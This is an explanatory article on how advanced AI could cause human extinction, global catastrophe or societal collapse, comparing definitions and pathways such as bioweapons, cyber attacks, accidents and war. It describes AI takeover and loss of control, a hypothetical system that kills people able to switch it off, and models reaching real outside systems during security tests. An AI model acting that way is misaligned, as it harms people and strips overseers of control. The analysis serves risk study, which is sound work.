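# Extinction, Global Catastrophe and Societal Collapse as Outcomes of Advanced AI

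## What counts as extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Researchers, company heads and governments have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, could cause several kinds of worldwide disaster. Human extinction means that every human dies, leaving no descendants or successors. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage. Societal collapse is the rapid and lasting loss of the institutions, infrastructure and economic organisation that sustain a society. Some warnings concern what researchers call permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any meaningful influence over the future.

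The proposed causes vary too. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes three: people using AI to wage more destructive wars, AI advancing dangerous sciences faster than anyone can govern them, and people losing control of a system that plans better than they do. Discussion of extinction centres on loss of control, usually through misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

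Evidence that AI could cause one of these outcomes is not enough to show that it could cause a more severe one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction. For example, a process that wrecks the world economy may not reach every scattered human population.

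### Deaths and permanence

Discussions of the end of the world often conflate how many people die with whether humanity can ever recover. A disaster could kill a large share of the population and still allow recovery, or kill few people and do permanent damage.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of everyone alive, according to estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh, but the world recovered. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom (2013) plotted world population over the past century, and the pandemic, the two world wars and the Holocaust barely showed on the curve. By contrast, if a regime took over the whole world without killing anyone and never lost power, every later generation would live with the result.

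Most of the specialist vocabulary developed around the question of whether harm is permanent. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by whether they affect one person (personal), a region or group (local) or the whole world (global), and by whether the victims can recover. People recover from an "endurable" risk or find ways to cope, even if it destroys a great deal, while a "terminal" risk kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. For example, car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential risks", meaning those whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

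IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that "terminal" is an odd word for this, since it covers outcomes that people can survive. Bostrom's examples include a life sentence and permanent enslavement. The label also leaves out some disasters that most people would expect it to include. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it. He said the same of a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan, even if it destroyed the cities attacked.

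### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's three

The 2002 paper divided existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". By 2013 Bostrom had replaced these with plainer classes, all of which turn on "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation may collapse and stay down, level off, or collapse and recover in an endless cycle.
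- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put it right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good order and later events ruin its prospects for good.

Extinction and stagnation can, at least in principle, be identified from facts alone. Identifying flawed realization also requires a value judgement, so people who agree on exactly what will happen may still disagree on whether it is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom openly accepted this. He also chose not to make badness part of the definition, so every premature extinction counts, even one that would be benign under some moral theory.

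Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilisation in a terrible form that has little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). These types match Bostrom's classes only loosely. Extinction and unrecovered collapse appear in both, and most flawed realizations would be dystopias in Ord's terms, but a civilisation that levels off somewhat above the present standard of living does not clearly fit any of Ord's three types.

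People living in a dystopia may not feel that they are in one, and may want their world to be the way it is. The online essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes examples from Ord, which include worlds that commit for ever to a single fundamentalist religion and worlds that never recognise some grave injustice.

An existential catastrophe can also happen before the deaths it leads to. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points to a passage on climate change in which Ord says that present actions might make a much later disaster almost certain, and that the present could then still be the time of the catastrophe. By the same reasoning, if humans irrevocably ceded control to AI systems in one decade and died out two centuries later as a result, the existential catastrophe would have happened in the decade when they ceded control.

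### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

Writers have used rough numbers to define global catastrophe. The best-known ones come from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. It counts a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It deliberately leaves the term vague between those levels. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, reduces this to a single threshold at roughly the higher level.

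The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 800 million deaths, eighty times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure. The 1918 pandemic meets their threshold but not the Foundation's.

Definitions of catastrophe also differ in what they count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, likewise sets the threshold at about 10% of humanity, but it counts everyone affected, not only those who die. Its examples for AI include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies and surveillance that keeps hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian control, both of which could happen without any deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes either several million deaths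 or severe disruption of the world's social and political order.

Authors differ on whether extinction counts as a global catastrophe. Grey and Segerie treat catastrophic and existential risks as mutually exclusive, because humanity can recover from the former but not the latter. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, use "catastrophe" more narrowly than either. The AI catastrophes they study end in human extinction or the end of civilisation, so a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity and then ended would not qualify.

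The Venn diagrams essay gives the most careful account. On Bostrom and Ćirković's numbers, global and existential catastrophes only partly overlap. Many global catastrophes are not existential, and a bloodless slide into permanent dystopia would be existential but not a global catastrophe, because it produces no spike in deaths or economic damage. Chin, who places existential catastrophes within global ones, avoids this objection only if such a slide counts as severe disruption of the global order, which is doubtful where most people welcome it.

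A reader who sees a probability for "AI catastrophe" therefore needs to check whether it includes extinction. Below, "global catastrophe" means a disaster that humanity survives, unless a source uses the term differently.

### Greaves's candidate definitions

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) is the fullest examination of the wider term. Greaves goes through definitions one by one, looking for cases that each gets wrong.

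The first and simplest definition she considers, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, has two problems. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs down. Extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. Second, if our descendants evolved enough for biologists to class them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing need have gone wrong.

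Greaves revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. "Earth-originating" replaces "on Earth" because people who had moved to other planets would still be people, and because a distant alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of this one. But the revised definition is too narrow. It leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors live by subsistence farming for the rest of history, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to hold the world permanently, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the planet can feed. Greaves wants a term that covers these cases, so she proposes counting anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if extinction is enormously bad, which some moral theories deny.

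*Loss of value after the fact.* The next proposal defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that fraction against the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Nobody can apply this definition with confidence at the time of the event. A worldwide dictatorship that looks permanent may fall after thirty years, in which case it was never an existential catastrophe. Trivial acts can also qualify. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which changes who meets whom and which children they have, and a century later one of the people born as a result founds a permanent tyranny. Greaves finds it a little strange to call that help a catastrophe but doesn't consider this a serious problem for the definition, because nobody could have foreseen the result or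 would have had reason to prevent the act.

*Loss of expected value.* The obvious remedy is to judge events by what one could reasonably expect of them. Expected value is the average value of all the possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question and X for immediate, painless extinction. C is then an existential catastrophe if

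E[V] − E[V after C] > α × (E[V] − E[V after X]),

where α stands for "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. Some invented numbers show how the test works. Let the future have an expected value of 100, and extinction a value of 0. A dictatorship takes over. A future under it is worth 2, a future after its overthrow is worth 100, and the chance of overthrow is 1%. The expected value drops to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or 2.98. The loss is about 97, which passes even the 90% test, despite the small chance that everything turns out well.

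The phrase "after C" raises a problem, which Greaves illustrates with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship seizes the world, and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows it is permanent. Everyone else hopes for a successful revolt until they find out. If "after C" means updating one's beliefs on learning that C has happened, the discovery drastically lowers expectations and so counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right. That seems wrong, because the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it.

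Greaves borrows a solution from decision theory called counterfactual imaging, which considers what C would cause and ignores what C would merely indicate. Learning about the dictatorship's grip does not tighten it, so the discovery is not counted. She also considers using objective chances instead of the evaluator's evidence, reasoning that the chance of recovery can be close to zero whether or not anyone knows it. But she worries that chances depend on the level of description (chemistry, psychology, political science), and that no level is obviously the right one.

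*Loss of potential.* Bostrom and Ord favour this wording, but "potential" can be read in three ways. If it means the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it. In a variant of the dictatorship example where humanity has a 1% chance of escape, the best possible future stays as good as before, yet the definition should plainly include the takeover. If "potential" means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition again excludes permanent tyranny, because tyrannies arise when people do not act well. The remaining reading is expected value, and Greaves concludes that one may as well use that term. She prefers to define the event as one that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She adds "permanent" to exclude a purely theoretical case in which a brief burst of suffering is so vast that it outweighs centuries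 of ordinary life, but everything then returns to normal.

This puts her at odds with Sienicki and Sienicki, who separate an outcome from its probability. For them, a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, just as a low chance of survival is not extinction. Greaves counts the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape as an existential catastrophe from the day it begins. If the revolt succeeds, she would describe a catastrophe followed by its opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe", a term she takes from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Her usage suits someone deciding today whether to prevent a takeover, but the stricter usage is better for checking a claim that humanity could never recover, because it does not treat a very unlikely recovery as impossible.

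### Whether successors count

Definitions classify replacement by machines differently. Suppose that AI systems without consciousness replace humanity and build a rich and capable civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this human extinction, since no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes the machines. He therefore classifies almost exactly this case, with great wealth but nobody to enjoy it, as flawed realization. Ord lists deliberate replacement by machines incapable of feeling as a dystopia that people might choose. On Greaves's repaired definition, the scenario is extinction, because sentient life has ended. She adds that on her broader view it need not be an existential catastrophe if the machines went on to create many other beings with good lives.

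Bostrom and Greaves both allow that if machines replaced humanity, and could feel and flourished, this might not be a catastrophe at all. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes a passage in which Ord likewise says that a focus on humanity is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. This would hardly reassure someone who fears that AI will kill their children. That person is using "extinction" in its ordinary sense, which makes for clearer argument because we can say what happened to the humans without first settling whether machines have experiences.

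### Collapse

The study of collapse began in archaeology and history, and its definitions describe single societies. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, including specialised occupations, layers of government and central coordination. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, described it in a 2019 article for the BBC as a rapid and enduring loss of population, identity and socio-economic complexity. An empire that broke up into villages with almost no deaths would have collapsed by Tainter's definition, but perhaps not by Kemp's.

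Neither definition requires a collapse to be global. Epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, and societies there collapsed while those of Europe and Asia survived. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is both global and irreversible. A global but reversible collapse is a global catastrophe.

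Irreversibility is the harder condition to meet. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring it from duration, since a society may remain collapsed for centuries and still be able to rebuild. Calling a collapse permanent therefore requires a reason why rebuilding would remain impossible. Bostrom had similarly argued that, since one might expect people to rebuild even after a global nuclear war, anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain what would stop them. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery is even harder to explain. Its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilisation repeatedly but too weak to cause human extinction, and attempts to learn from the previous collapse would have to fail every time.

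Recovery is the rebuilding of population, institutions and technology after a catastrophe or collapse. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock, keep working and recover.

Collapse is survivable because people can stay alive with much less than modern civilisation provides. Some populations depend less than others on power grids, global trade and central government, and some could survive the loss of all three, though in smaller numbers and worse conditions.

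### Five invented cases

The cases in the table are made up, and simple on purpose. Each entry assumes that the case unfolds exactly as described.

| Case | Deaths | Is the loss permanent? | Who holds control afterwards | Term that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 10% of humanity and ends | About 800 million | No; societies recover | The same governments and peoples as before | Global catastrophe |
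| No state anywhere functions for ten years, then states re-form | Unspecified; probably many, from hunger, disease and violence | No | Local groups at first, later new states | Societal collapse, worldwide but temporary; a global catastrophe too if enough people die |
| A dictatorship uses AI to rule the world for ever | Possibly few | Yes | A small group of humans | Existential catastrophe (unrecoverable dystopia) |
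| Humans live in comfort but can never again influence their future | Possibly none | Yes | AI systems | Permanent disempowerment; whether it is an existential catastrophe is open to dispute |
| Nobody survives | Everyone | Yes | No human; possibly AI systems | Human extinction; an existential catastrophe on nearly every definition |

Ten years without working states would clearly count as collapse by Tainter's definition, but it is a borderline case for Kemp, who requires an enduring loss. Like Bostrom's ten-year empire, it would be dreadful to live through but not existential, because it would end.

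The dictatorship and the comfortable humans scenario both last forever and may both involve no deaths, but they differ in who holds power. Under the dictatorship, some humans keep power and the AI does what they want. The comfortable humans have no power, and they may have lost it in different ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes. Loss of control is a broader notion, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it, even if the systems are far from ruling the world. Humans may also have lost power without a seizure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody has a realistic way to take the decisions back.

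The case of the comfortable humans is the hardest of the five to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as existential only if humans lose enough influence to curtail humanity's future potential, and they admit that this requires judging which kinds of influence matter. On Greaves's test, the answer depends largely on what the AI systems do with the future they control. Nearly all the expected value is lost if they leave most of that future empty or miserable, but much of it may survive if they fill it with good lives, human or otherwise. In that case the event might not qualify, even though humans had no say in it.

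## How AI could cause a global catastrophe that humanity survives

People could cause a global catastrophe with AI systems that have no goals of their own. Someone could use AI to help make a biological weapon or to shut down power grids and hospitals. Automated systems could fail accidentally, and governments could fight a war that AI made more likely or more deadly. More capable AI would make most of these disasters easier to cause, but none of them requires AI that is smarter than people.

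No known incident involving AI has killed close to the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of 800 million people. Arguments that AI could kill that many have to rely on tests of AI models and on much smaller incidents, some of which did not involve AI.

Chin describes each risk as a chain in which an event releases a hazard, or potential source of harm, and a consequence follows. In the biological case, the hazard is an AI model that could help make a weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The model counts as a hazard rather than a harm because the same abilities are useful in medical research. Chin then adds the steps in between and looks for places to break the chain, either early by limiting what models can do or later by limiting the damage.

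Chin does not estimate how likely any chain is or how many people it would kill, and each chain is one of many possible scenarios. But the method helps identify which steps the evidence covers. Most tests of AI models examine the hazard. A global catastrophe also depends on how far the harm spreads, why the response fails and what stops it, and much of that has little to do with AI.

### Biological attack

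In a deliberate pandemic, an attacker obtains and releases a pathogen that spreads from person to person, and travellers carry it abroad before health authorities recognise it. The response fails if tests, treatments and vaccines come too late or never reach most people. The epidemic ends when enough survivors are immune, people avoid one another for long enough, or vaccination stops the spread. By then hundreds of millions might be dead. To kill everyone, the disease would also have to reach isolated populations.

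Real attacks have stopped much earlier in the chain. Chin cites as a precedent the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so the attack harmed only those whom the spores reached. The perpetrator also had sophisticated laboratory equipment and expert knowledge. AI could supply some of that knowledge. Grey and Segerie suggest that one motivated person with AI assistance might do what used to take a team of experts.

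AI models have relevant knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. People usually acquire this practical knowledge only by working in a laboratory.

It is less clear how much the knowledge helps someone who wants to make a weapon. Researchers investigate this with "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and tested outdated models. A more recent study found that a model without safeguards helped substantially. It used stand-in tasks, because studying real weapons development could break laws and treaties or spread dangerous information. Even a large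 effect is therefore indirect evidence about the first step in the chain.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had no definitive evidence that their models were dangerous enough to require the safeguards, but could not rule it out. Adding safeguards on those grounds is evidence that a company is unsure how dangerous its model is, which is weaker than evidence that the model would enable an attack.

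Company safeguards also don't cover most specialised biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data. Most of these tools are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Researchers have used one to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people. Designs from these tools often fail, so someone still has to make and test them.

Sceptics' main argument is that an attacker must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult physical procedures, however good an AI's advice is. This is a good argument about a lone novice, but it is weaker for a state programme or a group of trained biologists, who may already have the equipment and skills and need help with one particular problem.

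Uplift studies are informative only about the chance that a group trying to start a pandemic makes a working weapon, which is one of several factors in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year there is a 10% chance that a group seriously tries, a 5% chance that it makes a working weapon, a 10% chance that the outbreak then crosses continents, and a 20% chance that the response fails so badly that a tenth of humanity dies. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe that year. If AI raised the chance of making a working weapon to 20%, the total would be 4 in 10,000. If AI also sped up vaccine development enough to halve the chance of a failed response, the total would drop to 2 in 10,000. AI might also lead more groups to try, because some that once thought the project hopeless might reconsider, and an uplift study cannot measure that.

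### Cyber attack

A cyber attack would cause mass deaths indirectly, by cutting off the electricity or communications that hospitals, waterworks and food distributors depend on. The attacker would break into widely used software or a utility's control systems, and the same attack would succeed against other organisations that run that software. The response would fail if engineers could not restore services faster than the attacker disrupted them. The deaths would stop when essential services returned, even if staff had to run them by hand.

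Chin notes that the harm from a cyberattack depends heavily on the target and that people do not usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic. Chin cites Stuxnet as a precedent, a 2010 computer worm that reportedly led to the loss of 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet is good evidence that code can wreck machinery, but it damaged equipment at only one plant.

The evidence about AI's hacking ability has changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish by itself. In long operations, AI systems lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. In the closest case, an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, the attacker automated 80–90% of the work and humans stepped in only for critical decisions.

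By December, models could run a whole attack unaided, at least in simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. Some earlier simulations contained a weak route for models to find, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

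Several test conditions helped the models. As Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, like an intruder who already had a foothold, though the models had no login credentials. The task may have been harder because the models had no internet access and because the network was smaller than most companies' networks, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

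Zero Energy is strong evidence of a capability, but it doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. A global catastrophe would require damage to a great many networks at once.

The institute said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tested the ability to plan and carry out an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results against real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated "Elite".

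Attacks outside the laboratory have been less inventive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI since September 2026 (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers typically combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The software works faster than people and searches more thoroughly for weaknesses, but none of those it exploited was new. The agency thinks good standard security could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

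In *Cyber chief*, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks would threaten services that people need to stay alive, but the warning is not a forecast of mass casualties.

Safeguards on commercial models offer only partial protection. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers who run a capable open model on their own computers avoid OpenAI's restrictions.

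### Whether defenders gain as much

AI also helps defenders, because it can find the same flaws for developers as for attackers, and developers may be able to fix them first. There are signs that this is happening on a large scale. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

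This assessment is a little hard to reconcile with the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC announced three weeks later. Attackers may have started using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, or the increase may have come too late for the assessment to include it. We cannot tell from the two announcements which explanation is right.

Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers have the advantage for now. Martin explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage they are trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action.

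Chismon's argument is convincing for automated responses on a running network. It applies less to finding flaws before software goes into use, when developers can test a fix without disrupting anyone. Current AI-driven attacks are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

Few attackers want a global catastrophe, which is probably the best reason not to treat a rise in cyber attacks as a sign that one is approaching. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. Criminals who want money gain nothing from killing millions of potential victims. This reasoning is weaker for states at war and does not apply to accidents.

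### Accidents in critical systems

Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts react quickly to one another, small faults can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, for example, one very large order to sell stock-index futures, followed by selling from high-speed trading algorithms, wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and nobody died.

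A deadly AI accident would have to disrupt something people cannot do without. For example, AI agents at many companies could manage electricity and food deliveries, and a fault in one could lead the others to cut supplies. The disruption could spread before operators understood it, and too few people might remember how to run the systems by hand. It would end when engineers isolated the faulty software and restored deliveries, though damaged equipment and spoiled food would take time to replace. If supplies failed for long enough, institutions might also break down, and the accident would become a societal collapse.

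Security tests of AI have already led to small-scale accidents. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies. OpenAI has referred to the exploitation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved. In most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

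These incidents are evidence that a safeguard failed, because a test should keep a model away from outside systems. They do not establish that the models had harmful aims of their own. Getting in with an exposed password is also weak evidence of how the same models would fare against a well-defended power company. Martin's account mentions no casualties and no spread to further organisations, so the incidents are evidence that an accident could start this way, but not that it could grow into a global catastrophe.

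### War

AI could contribute to a war without being used to fight it. Chin describes a pathway in which states race to develop AI, tension rises, and a minor event, possibly unrelated to AI, sets off a conflict. Chin quotes David Sacks, the US government's "AI and Crypto Czar", saying that "the United States must win the AI race". Remarks like this are evidence of rivalry, which does not always lead to war. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but their rivalry made wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense.

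AI could also make a war harder to stop. Grey and Segerie worry about autonomous weapons that remove human oversight from decisions to kill. If such weapons registered a malfunction as an attack and struck back, commanders might have little time to notice the error. The fighting could then spread through alliances or escalate to nuclear weapons, while diplomats struggled to keep up and leaders doubted the information from their own systems. Hunger and disease could keep killing people for years after a ceasefire or defeat ended the fighting.

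This route has the least evidence behind it. The institute can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but there is no comparable test of whether an AI race will lead to war. Chin finds it hard even to identify the hazard and the event, since almost anything could be the trigger.

Multiplying probabilities, as in the pandemic example, is also less useful here because the steps affect one another. If one government fears a sudden AI-enabled attack, it may prepare to strike first, which gives its rival more reason to do the same. Different routes can also combine. Chin imagines an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to launch a cyber attack on an autonomous weapons system. Even with a perfect measurement of the regime's hacking ability, we would have little idea how many people would die, because that would depend on what the weapons did next and how the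 government that owned them responded.

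## How AI could lead to societal collapse, and whether societies recover

A society can survive a disaster but be less able to survive the next one. Enough such harms, none catastrophic on its own, could leave a society so fragile that an ordinary shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in this way.

She calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in which small disruptions build up and weaken resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. In the more familiar view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI system (one more capable than people) causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a system told to make as many paperclips as possible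 seizes the world's resources and may kill the people who could switch it off.

The hypotheses differ in how the catastrophe comes about, but not necessarily in how it ends. Gradual harm could in principle end in extinction, and an overt takeover could leave people alive. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the accumulative hypothesis, in which the harms add up to a non-existential catastrophe. A collapse followed by recovery fits only this weaker version.

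### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The analysis begins with a disturbance, such as a bug in an AI model that other software depends on. The disturbance spreads through the connections and may grow, either because one system compounds another's errors or because the effects return to where they began and start another round. If the disturbance pushes the whole system past a threshold, the system changes abruptly.

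She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. For example, if a government uses AI to watch its citizens and they resist, the government may watch them more closely, which provokes more resistance and weakens democratic institutions further.

In a decisive catastrophe, one AI system has access to almost everything, and each resource it gains helps it gain more. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less powerful systems each disturb a few parts of society. These disturbances lead to collapse only if they make one another worse and wear down society's ability to correct them faster than people learn to cope. The second condition is more doubtful, because organisations that suffer repeated failures often improve their defences.

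### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an invented scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new jobs have appeared, partly because AI systems handle their own maintenance. Governments have not raised enough tax to fund an adequate basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and people who know that AI is watching them censor themselves. Homes are full of connected devices that criminals can hijack and use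 to attack power grids.

Then an AI-driven cyber attack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services, and already unstable financial markets crash. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more serious errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that the collapse could be irreversible.

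The scenario shows clearly how one harm could worsen another, but it illustrates accumulation poorly because the trigger is so large. Kasirzadeh writes that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down. But an attack that blacks out three continents might cause a global catastrophe even in a healthy society. A better example would start with a shock that societies have survived before, such as a regional blackout, and explain why they could not survive it this time.

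The last step has the least support, because Kasirzadeh does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding after the wars. Her scenario is therefore a better argument for a severe collapse than for a permanent one.

### What would weaken a society

*Shared models and infrastructure.* Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions depend on the same AI models, their failures may be correlated. Suppose ten electricity companies each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model, and every failure comes from a flaw that affects all its users at once, the chance is 1%. Each company is as reliable as before, but when one fails, the others fail too and cannot help it.

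*Loss of trust in information.* In an emergency, officials may need people to boil their water, stay at home or leave their money in the bank. If AI-generated fakes are common, some people will follow false instructions and others will ignore real ones. Kasirzadeh adds that AI could convincingly imitate people's friends and relatives, so private messages would be no more reliable than public ones. Distrust seems unlikely to bring down a society by itself, since states have continued to function during wars full of rumour and propaganda. It is more dangerous during a shock that requires a quick response.

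Mass unemployment caused by AI would reduce consumer spending and income tax revenue just as more people needed support. Unpaid loans could weaken banks, and angry voters could bring down governments. But an economy can keep growing while most people lose their jobs, which would not be a collapse, although people might gradually lose influence over how the economy runs. Unemployment leads to collapse only if it halts production or destroys public order. Whether it does depends heavily on how widely governments share the gains from automation.

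*Weakened institutions.* In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make the most far-reaching claim, that AI systems are likely to destroy the rule of law, universities and the free press by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people from one another. They think institutions adapt and stay legitimate because the people in them cooperate, challenge one another and answer for what they do. For instance, a court that let AI draft its judgments might work faster, but its judges would get less practice at spotting bad ones.

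Hartzog and Silbey argue from how institutions work and do not measure what happened to institutions that adopted AI. Their argument also concerns democratic life in particular. Many countries without a free press or independent courts have supplied food and electricity for decades, so a society could lose both institutions without collapsing. Weak administration threatens survival more directly, because an agency that has handed grid repair, pension payments and relief work to AI may no longer employ anyone who can do these jobs when the AI fails.

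### Who would be responsible

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them. Their paper, *TASRA*, describes six types:

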